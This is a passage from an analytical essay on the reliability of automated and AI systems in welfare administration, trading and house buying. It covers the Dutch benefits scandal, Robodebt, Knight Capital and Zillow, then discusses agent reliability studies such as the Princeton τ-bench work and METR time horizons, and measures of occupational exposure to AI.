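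Officials used the model to help choose which parents to investigate, but decided for themselves what happened next. They read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €12,000 and lacked a receipt for €300 could therefore owe €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments. Some of the worst cases began without the model, when officials stopped payments to all the clients of a childminding agency they suspected. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

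In terms of the break-even rule, the model affected how often officials wrongly suspected someone and whom they suspected, while the law and the officials determined the loss per failure. Under a fairer law, a parent with an unfairly high score would only have had to find some receipts. Officials would still have ruined the parents they investigated if they had not used the model, though perhaps fewer of those parents would have been foreigners.

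A model that learns from past investigations can also make an existing bias worse. If officials check foreigners twice as often as Dutch citizens, they will find more mistakes among foreigners, even if both groups make the same number. A model trained on the number of mistakes found would then select foreigners for checks more often. Fixed rules like Robodebt's don't make bias worse in this way, and anyone allowed to read them can see what they do.

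### Why correction took years

All three governments made citizens prove their innocence. This saves an agency money because it spends nothing on people who don't reply. But people may not reply because they have moved, are ill, lack internet access or don't understand the letter. These problems are more common among people who need welfare, so the errors fell on those least able to contest them. Michigan's state auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice to people accused of fraud in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

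A low number of appeals is poor evidence that an agency's decisions are sound. Open Minds reports that in Michigan, only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. The agency's full review covered people who had not appealed, and most of them had also been wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

Successful appeals didn't expose the fault in Australia either. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The department corrected each person's debt but ignored the tribunal's reasoning and kept using the method. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

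By then the problem was public. Newspapers had been reporting many false debts since December 2016, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. By late January of that year, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The final total was 433,000 people, so even allowing for debts from the earlier trials, most of the harm probably came after the fault was public, because those with the power to stop the system were unwilling to act on it.

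The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on welfare and letting independent experts examine the rules inside automated systems. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures seem more useful than requiring a person to approve each decision, because a caseworker sees only one case at a time, as did the doctors who used the sepsis model.

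### The case for automating anyway

Slow caseworkers can do a great deal of harm. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that the state's agency paid $39 billion to 3.5 million people during the pandemic, at least $3.9 billion of it improperly. The agency then had too many suspicious claims to investigate. Michigan Capitol Confidential, citing a state audit, reports that about 800,000 fraud investigations were open in December 2022, and that the agency had not paid the claim in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but an honest person who waits months for unemployment benefits can lose a home too. Fast, accurate software could have paid honest claimants sooner.

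A welfare department can repeat a mistake for decades without Robodebt's kind of automation. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* describes another unlawful method, which Australian officials used from at least 1991 until 2020. When it wasn't clear which fortnight someone had earned their pay in, they spread it over two or more fortnights. This may have affected 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people, far more than Robodebt did, but the errors were probably much smaller, at A$62.70 over four weeks in Klapdor's example. Software may have made some of these calculations, so we can't infer from this how often caseworkers err.

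The correct answer is sometimes hard for anyone to work out. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), in the High Court of Australia, concerned a grocery worker with irregular hours who had mistakenly reported pay after tax. The worker's weekly payslips did not match the benefit fortnights, and the department couldn't establish in which fortnight some of the income was earned. Simpler reporting rules would help such a person more than a better caseworker or a better model would.

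Caseworkers can also be inconsistent or prejudiced. Two of them may treat the same missing payslip differently, and one may be more suspicious of a foreign name. Software at least gives the same answer to the same facts, and an auditor can test it more thoroughly than any caseworker by running it on thousands of invented claims that differ only in the applicant's nationality. Such testing is an advantage only if the agency allows it and acts on the result.

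### How to compare software with caseworkers

In the Michigan review, the agency reversed 44% of fraud findings made with an investigator and 85% of those made without one. This difference does not establish that caseworkers do better than the software, because the agency did not assign cases at random and investigators may have received different kinds of cases. The review also covered only people accused of fraud, so it did not measure how much fraud the software or the staff missed.

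A fair trial would assign incoming claims at random to caseworkers, to software, or to caseworkers using software. Independent reviewers would then check a sample from each group, including claims that raised no suspicion and decisions that nobody appealed. They would work out the right answer from the original wage records without knowing which group a claim came from. They would count false accusations, missed overpayments, underpayments, and the time each person waited. The agency would have to count claimants' losses as well as its own.

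Detecting rare errors takes a large trial, as the first section explains, but Robodebt's error was common enough to find in a small one. Among people on unemployment benefit who had earnings, only about 5% earned a steady income. An officer checking 20 of their files against payslips could have expected to find uneven earnings in about 19. The department could have done this in a few days, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating its own trials.

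## Traders and house buyers: losing money to a flaw in the program

Trading is probably the office work most like a game against an opponent. If a firm's program pays too much for something, people will keep selling to it until the price changes, even if they don't know why the price is wrong. Researchers had to train an adversary to find KataGo's blind spot in Go, but a seller can spot an overpayment just by comparing prices. Losses also become visible sooner than they did in Robodebt, which ran for four years. A share trader can usually see a loss the same day, though a company that buys houses may not know until it tries to resell them.

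### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

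Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

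In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting activated Power Peg, which turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

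Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, Knight stayed connected to the market while its engineers looked for the cause. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight's program was ordinary software that had learned nothing from data, so its failure is not evidence that AI models are brittle. But it does show that speed can make a common mistake much more expensive. A clerk who lost count might have filled one customer's order twice, whereas Knight lost about $10 million a minute. An AI agent with the same access to the market could lose money just as fast.

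Knight Capital (2012) said the loss had set off a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its survival without new money. Within a week, a group of financial firms invested $400 million for the equivalent of 73% of the company, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. Knight's parent company merged with one of the investors, GETCO, in July 2013. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the original loss, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls.

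### How an accurate model can overpay

Zillow, an American property website, lost more than Knight, and its losses had much more to do with a model's predictions. From 2018 to 2021, its Zillow Offers business bought, repaired and resold houses. Zillow already published automated estimates of house values. Their median error was 2.65% for houses on the market and 7.26% for the rest, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021.

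A company can lose money using a model whose errors cancel out on average if sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose every house in a town is worth $300,000 to a company after repairs and selling costs. The company's model values a third of the houses correctly, a third $20,000 too low and a third $20,000 too high. The company offers $5,000 less than each estimate to leave itself a profit. Owners know what their houses are worth and refuse anything below $300,000, so the company buys only the houses it overvalued, at $315,000 each, and loses $15,000 on every one.

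| Model's estimate | Offer | Owner's decision | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | $275,000 | Refuses | Nothing |
| $300,000 | $295,000 | Refuses | Nothing |
| $320,000 | $315,000 | Accepts | Loses $15,000 |

The company loses $15,000 on every house it buys, even though its estimates are exactly right on average. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when the other side of a deal knows more than you do and can turn down the deals that would have been good for you.

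Real owners will often take less for a quick and certain sale. If they accept $10,000 less than their houses are worth, the company also buys the correctly valued houses and makes $5,000 on each, but it still loses an average of $5,000 per purchase. To earn $5,000 per house, it would have to offer $25,000 below its estimates, and then only a third of owners would sell.

A house buyer whose median pricing error is modest can still overpay heavily for some houses. Zillow (2021) told investors on an earnings call that it bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. If those sellers owned the 10% of houses it overvalued most, and its errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 7.26%, it would have overvalued their houses by about 19% on average. This is an extreme case, because people also sell for convenience, and Zillow's offers may have been more accurate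 than its public estimates. Its actual losses were much smaller.

### When the housing market turned

A wrong forecast for the whole market is a correlated failure because it affects every house the company owns, whereas adverse selection affects one house at a time. Zillow had to predict prices three to six months ahead because repairs and resale took time. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that the company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each house. Instead it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth quarter.

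The spring profit also came from a forecasting error, since it was far outside the target range. A company that judges its model by profit may not notice such errors until they cause losses. Zillow had tested its plan on historical data, but Barton said the pandemic had brought an unprecedented rise in house prices. This is distribution shift, and more testing on the same data would not have revealed it.

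Zillow bought about 3,800 houses in the second quarter, according to Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint*. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow wanted to grow, but a forecast that is too high can also cause such a jump, because more owners accept generous offers. The company's purchases then peak when it should be buying the fewest houses. The value of the houses on Zillow's books rose from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months.

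Meanwhile the market was cooling. Across all companies that make quick offers for houses online, the typical markup between purchase and resale prices fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, so Zillow wasn't the only company under pressure. Experienced human buyers might also have misjudged the cooling market, and without their results for the same months, we can't tell how much worse the model did.

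Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses in October 2021 and two weeks later decided to close the business. That year it wrote down the value of its houses by $407.9 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax. The company let go 2,000 workers, a quarter of its staff, according to The Real Deal (2022). Unlike taxi drivers, who may lose work because robotaxis drive well, these workers lost their jobs partly because Zillow's forecasts were poor.

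### Limits on the loss

A position limit caps how much a program can buy or sell. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so a limit that stopped trading at $2 million might have kept the loss to around $140,000. If the program had taken a minute to stop, the loss would have been about $10 million.

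Checking each order against a limit takes time, so a trading firm that makes its money by being a fraction of a second ahead of others loses some trades. The delay doesn't matter to a house buyer, and a cap on the value of the houses it owns limits its losses. At the rate of Zillow's third-quarter write-down, a company with $1 billion of houses would have lost about $75 million instead of $304 million. But Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, so a tight cap might also have prevented it from ever making money.

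An automatic halt stops a program when it behaves strangely. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its program with the orders coming in. Such a comparison would have shown the fault almost immediately. A halt will sometimes stop a program that is working properly. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 an hour and a false alarm shuts it down for an hour every month. The false alarms cost $2.4 million a year, which is worth paying if the halt prevents a loss like Knight's at least once in about 190 years. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems needed a way to stop.

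A person who can stop a program can respond to problems that no rule covers, but is slow. If a program is losing $10 million a minute, spending five minutes working out what is wrong costs $50 million. Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and sent no alerts. They also had no procedure for such an emergency. The best instruction is probably to disconnect the program before diagnosing the problem, even though this means losing money on some false alarms.

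Stopping also doesn't cancel a company's existing agreements. When Zillow announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had already contracted to buy. A limit for such a business therefore has to count the houses it has contracted to buy as well as those it owns.

### Losses that spread

Knight's owners chose to invest in a fast trading business, and they bore most of its $460 million loss. Much of that money went to whoever was on the other side of the trades, so society as a whole lost far less. In a car crash or a missed cancer, by contrast, nobody gains what the victim loses.

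But some of the people affected had not chosen the risk. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC found that some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Fortune (2022) argues that Zillow probably helped to bid up house prices, and says that it often outbid people who wanted a home to live in. Zillow disputes that it competed with them, saying that it resold houses quickly and that most were not yet on the market when it bought them. People who sold to Zillow gained when it overpaid. It bought one house for $350,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000.

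The larger danger is that many firms make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten investment funds own the same shares, and every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%. If the funds use different models, bad news might lead two of them to sell $1 billion each, and the price would fall by 2%. If all ten use similar models and each sells $1 billion, the price would fall by 10%. A fund that had bought $500 million of shares with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money would then lose $50 million, half of its own money. Its lenders might make it sell more shares, which would lower the price further.

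A safety limit that protects one fund from its own mistake can make this worse when many funds reach it at once. If every fund must sell after a 5% fall, the first sales trigger the others. A limit that only stops a program from trading doesn't add to the selling, but it removes a possible buyer.

Supervisors have warned about this mechanism, but they don't yet have good data on it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told the G20 in October 2025 that regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board listed market correlations among the risks particularly hard to monitor. The Financial Stability Board (2025) also examined financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. Two funds could react alike without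 sharing their plans if they build on the same supplier's model. In November, Oezcan (2025), a member of the board's secretariat, described the adoption of AI in finance as "not yet transformational".

In April 2026 the Bank of England said it was working with other countries' authorities to study how AI agents might affect trading. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the tests focus on "herding", where agents all sell together and deepen a fall in prices. The Bank had not yet seen AI used in ways that threatened the whole system, according to AllMind's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, an automated news summary. In July the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) highlighted a different risk from advanced AI, that of cyberattacks and disrupted operations. It also warned that investors were using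 more borrowed money in equity markets, which would make any wave of selling worse.

We can't estimate how likely such a wave is from Knight or Zillow, because each was a single firm making its own mistake. A fund can't find out by testing its own model either, because the result depends on what the other nine funds would do on the same morning. A supervisor could test several firms' models together, and the Bank of England's simulations will be most informative if they include models that firms actually use.

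## Whether more capable models are more reliable

Most of the failures in the earlier sections involved systems older than today's AI models, so an employer might expect newer models to fail less. Researchers disagree about how much less. Some think reliability comes with capability, because a model that understands requests better should also cope with odd wording, notice its own mistakes and get the same task right every time. Others think reliability is a separate property that developers have to work on directly. KataGo fits the second view, since it plays far better than any human and three attempts to defend Go programs against the ring attack failed. But a Go program facing a determined opponent may be a poor guide to how reliably an office agent would deal with ordinary customers.

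### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general tasks, each with one correct answer, that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

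The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they rewrote the instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, reformatted the data, and made some of the agent's tools fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation was.

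Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task,

*consistency on that task = (2p − 1)²,*

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times and succeed in 60% of their attempts. The first always completes the same three tasks and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The second succeeds three times out of five on every task, so it scores only 0.04. An employer can find out which cases defeat the first agent and give those to staff. With the second agent, somebody has to check everything.

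An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score on it. If a new model raises the success rate on that task from none out of five to four out of five, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although the agent has become more useful. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Another reason, they suggest, is that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between attempts.

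### Mixed results

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when they succeed.

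Rephrasing instructions reduced agents' performance more than making their tools fail. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models handled rephrasing well, probably because those tasks allow few actions. On the general tasks, several models did much worse, since an agent that slightly misreads a question may start searching for the wrong thing and never recover. Nearly all the models handled tool failures well, but that test seems to have been easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' published procedure, the software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, then makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees any error, so only about 2% of calls would end in a failure that the agent had to deal with.

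Other findings support the view that more capable models are more reliable. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone automating refunds. Calibration also improved, meaning that agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a checker can't use its confidence to choose which cases to review. That requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on the general tasks it stagnated and, for some of the newest models, got worse.

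Two OpenAI models released four months apart show how much results on the airline tasks can change. The figures come from the study's website, in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.872 | 1.000 |
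| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The failure rate fell by 48%, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 42%, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy in this comparison. But the samples are small. The website's figures match three runs of each task, not the five the paper describes, so each model apparently had only 78 runs. On that count, the rise in consistency means that five tasks had mixed results instead of six, and the change in rule-breaking means that five runs broke rules instead of four. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so at least one was rated high.

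GPT-5.5 did worse on the general tasks. It succeeded 62.8% of the time and scored 0.61 for consistency and 0.79 for overall reliability, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

The improvement in discrimination could matter a good deal to an employer. Suppose a person checks the half of cases in which the agent is least confident and corrects every error among them. If confidence follows one bell curve for successes and another for failures, GPT-5.2's scores imply that this would catch about 56% of its errors, leaving errors in 17 of every 100 cases. GPT-5.5's scores imply that it would catch about 75%, leaving errors in five. This is a large gain, but the refund desk in the first section could tolerate only one failure in 200. The gain also rests on just 16 failed runs, and Rabanser and colleagues judge that only two Claude models showed even a modest ability to distinguish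 their successes from their failures on the airline tasks.

A newer model can also be worse. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 under matching settings, both in success rate and over repeated runs. Toloka ran the test itself and tested the two models at different times, and some of the differences could be due to chance. Even so, an employer shouldn't assume an upgrade will be at least as reliable as the model it replaces.

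### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. They accept that a perfect model would not need this measurement, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain.

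That reply shows that reliability is worth measuring, but better models may still deliver it. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Accuracy could become so high that nobody minds if the remaining failures are unpredictable. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where agents do high-stakes work unsupervised, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Slow progress could also be fast enough, since reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising at a constant rate. They consider this unrealistic because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

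They also designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores. This makes sense for studying the nature of failures, but it means that the failure rate can fall while the reliability score stays flat. An employer whose agent now fails half as often is better off, even if the remaining failures are as unpredictable as before. The overall score also leaves out safety, so it doesn't reflect the decrease in rule-breaking.

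Inconsistency may also be easier to fix than the study suggests. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success at each attempt, the majority answer of five attempts is right about 94% of the time. The agent would have to work out all five answers before acting, so that it doesn't, for example, issue the same refund five times. This takes five times as much computing, but computing often costs less than a worker's time. Taking a majority vote doesn't help with tasks that the agent always gets wrong.

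Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two tests and connected the models to tools in only one way for each, and a different setup might be more reliable. They relied on an AI judge to assess violations, which can make mistakes. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its answers, which may make it look more consistent than it would be in normal use. The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, so it doesn't show how the agents would cope with people trying to cheat them. Readers of the preprint found a mistake in how it stated the consistency calculation, which the conference version corrects. The preprint's widely repeated range of 30% to 75% for consistency is therefore out of date.

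Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that makes decisions about people can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these figures measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

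According to The Decoder, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more in May 2026. A secondhand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours. An employer who would accept at most one failure in five can therefore hand over only much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

Some gap between the two horizons is inevitable. Under the constant failure rate discussed in the first section, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability

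*½^(t/h).*

The 80% horizon is then 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1.5% of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is longer than the three hours reported for Mythos. The table compares these horizons with those from a curve of the type METR fits, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%.

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure per hour | Curve through the reported figures |
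|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and even the first is uncertain, because METR says values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

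METR's results for GPT-5 help explain why the measured gap is wider than the simple model predicts. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. So the kind of task matters as well as its length. Some short tasks are nearly impossible for a given model, so giving it shorter jobs doesn't eliminate these failures.

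Consistent failures are better for employers than random ones, because employers can look for the kinds of task that a model always fails. A person still has to run each kind several times to find out whether the model always fails it.

METR's results offer some support for the view that more capable models are more reliable. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If all of them doubled every four months, the four-minute horizon in the table would grow to more than eight hours after seven doublings, or 28 months.

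Even then, the model could not do everything an office worker does in a day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. Models do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically. METR also times people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the company's code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon may represent less than two hours of that employee's work.

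### Tests built from paid work

Two tests from 2025 use work closer to what employers buy, and their first results seem to contradict each other. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. People compared the AI's finished work with an expert's, and in some occupations they judged the AI's work better more than half the time. The Remote Labor Index collected complex projects from freelancers, and the AI agents of the time could automate fewer than 3% of them. The models tested are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how much the choice of test matters.

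Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the tasks, since each group of researchers made its own. The standard for success also differs. In GDPval, an AI's work can have flaws and still win a comparison if the grader likes the expert's version less. A freelance project has to be good enough for a client to accept as a whole. An AI that gets each part of a 20-part project right 84% of the time, independently of the others, could look strong when tested on one part at a time, but it would complete the entire project only about 3% of the time.

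A win rate also leaves out how much harm the losing work would do.

In a test by Somerstep and colleagues, an AI agent generally followed the right steps but often got details wrong. They used a language model to write almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from official descriptions of tasks in nine occupations, and gave them to an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Few scenarios scored highly on every measure. When a simulated user helped, the agent followed the steps better but made more mistakes in its tool calls and more claims that the results didn't support. A worker who guides an agent through a task therefore still needs to check the details. AI models also ran and graded the scenarios, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

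These tests are weaker evidence for the second view than they may seem, because a freelance project can fail when the agent lacks a skill, such as video editing, that a more capable model would have. To show that reliability is a separate problem, researchers would have to give agents the same projects several times and check whether they fail any they had completed before. The Princeton study repeats its tasks in this way, but they are less like paid work.

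### How long the remaining improvement might take

The two views may differ mostly on how long each tenfold cut in unreliability takes. Rabanser and colleagues say each cut is about as hard as the last, and the curve drawn through the Mythos figures roughly fits this pattern. On that curve, moving from 90% to 99% reliability on a task of fixed length requires a time horizon about 18 times as long, and moving from 99% to 99.9% requires one about 16 times as long. If horizons doubled every four months, an agent that did a task with 99% reliability today would reach 99.9% in about 16 months and 99.999% in about four years.

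That estimate could easily be wrong, because it extends a curve based on success rates of 50% and 80% into a range that nobody has measured. Rare failures may also have different causes from common ones. As a model improves, it may stop making ordinary mistakes but keep a few blind spots, like KataGo's, that more practice of the same kind doesn't remove.

More capable models seem to have fewer ordinary failures and to break rules less often. There is much less evidence that greater capability makes the remaining failures predictable, particularly in open-ended work. Falling failure rates may be enough for a job where a person checks the output, but an employer needs evidence about rare failures when an agent acts alone and one mistake would do great damage. Confirming 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

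## Which occupations combine exposure to AI with costly mistakes

Official statistics give a rough idea of the saving from automating a task and the loss from each undetected failure, two quantities in the break-even rule from the first section. An occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, indicates the saving. Answers to a survey question about how serious mistakes are indicate the loss. Together they can identify where unreliable systems would do the most damage, but neither measures how often AI fails in a given occupation.

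### Measuring exposure

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources. Three are theoretical, with one based on a survey about whether ten kinds of AI application were related to the abilities a job requires, and two based on judgments of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The remaining two sources match records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to descriptions of work.

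BLS ranks occupations separately on three theoretical measures of AI exposure and two measures of AI usage, then takes the median rank for each type. If an occupation scores higher than 90%, 85% and 70% of the others on the theoretical measures, and higher than 80% and 60% on the usage measures, its medians are 85% and 70%. An algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. The most exposed group has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, and includes web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed.

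BLS says that its categories are not forecasts of job losses, wages or adoption, and that they don't distinguish automation from augmentation. The categories are also relative, so if AI became able to do twice as much of every job, the ranks would stay the same.

The five theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and most of them cover only language. The usage records are newer, but they don't identify the user's occupation, so a café owner who asks Claude to draft a lease may add to the measured exposure of lawyers.

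The sources also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, which leaves out bottlenecks such as the shortage of people to review AI-written code. BLS generally adjusts its separate employment projections for new technology, including AI, only when there is convincing evidence for a change.

Many exposure measures share a data source, so agreement between them is limited evidence that they are accurate. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a correlation of 0.83 between two of the theoretical measures that BLS uses, but both draw on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. So did 16 of the 19 main studies reviewed by Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*. If O*NET describes an occupation badly, most of these studies will probably get it wrong in the same way. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers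 in the Age of AI*, found that exposure models differ markedly in their predictions even with this shared data. They averaged five models to reduce the effect of any one model's assumptions.

### Measuring the cost of a mistake

O*NET also asks workers how serious the result would "usually be" if they made a mistake that was "not easily correctable". It turns their answers into a rating from 1 to 5 for each occupation. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that republishes the ratings, gives an average of 3.03 across 894 occupations. Family doctors score 4.97 and pharmacists 4.83, while bartenders score 1.42 and tutors 1.38.

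These ratings are too crude to put into the break-even rule. Motorcycle mechanics and nuclear reactor operators both score 4.61, slightly above anaesthesiologists at 4.53. A mechanic's mistake can kill a rider, but a reactor operator's could force a city to evacuate. Because the scale stops at 5 and measures the usual result of a mistake, the ratings don't distinguish these two jobs and leave out the rare disasters that can account for most of the average loss.

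Workers also rate only their own occupation and have no common standard to compare it with. Some may exaggerate the importance of their work, and others may have become used to its dangers.

The question doesn't cover how often mistakes happen or how many are hard to correct. For a programmer, deleting the only copy of a customer database is hard to correct, but most faulty changes are easy to reverse. A high rating could therefore describe a mistake a worker makes once in a career. The question also doesn't cover who suffers the consequences, which affects whether an employer will take them into account.

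### Four kinds of occupation

The table sorts 12 occupations by exposure to AI and by how serious a mistake would be. Numbers in brackets are O*NET's consequence-of-error ratings. The other placements rest partly on judgement, based on the cases in earlier sections.

| | Mistakes usually minor | Mistakes often serious |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure to language models | Customer service representatives, web developers, bookkeepers, creative writers (1.57) | Pharmacists (4.83), lawyers, radiologists, insurance claims adjusters |
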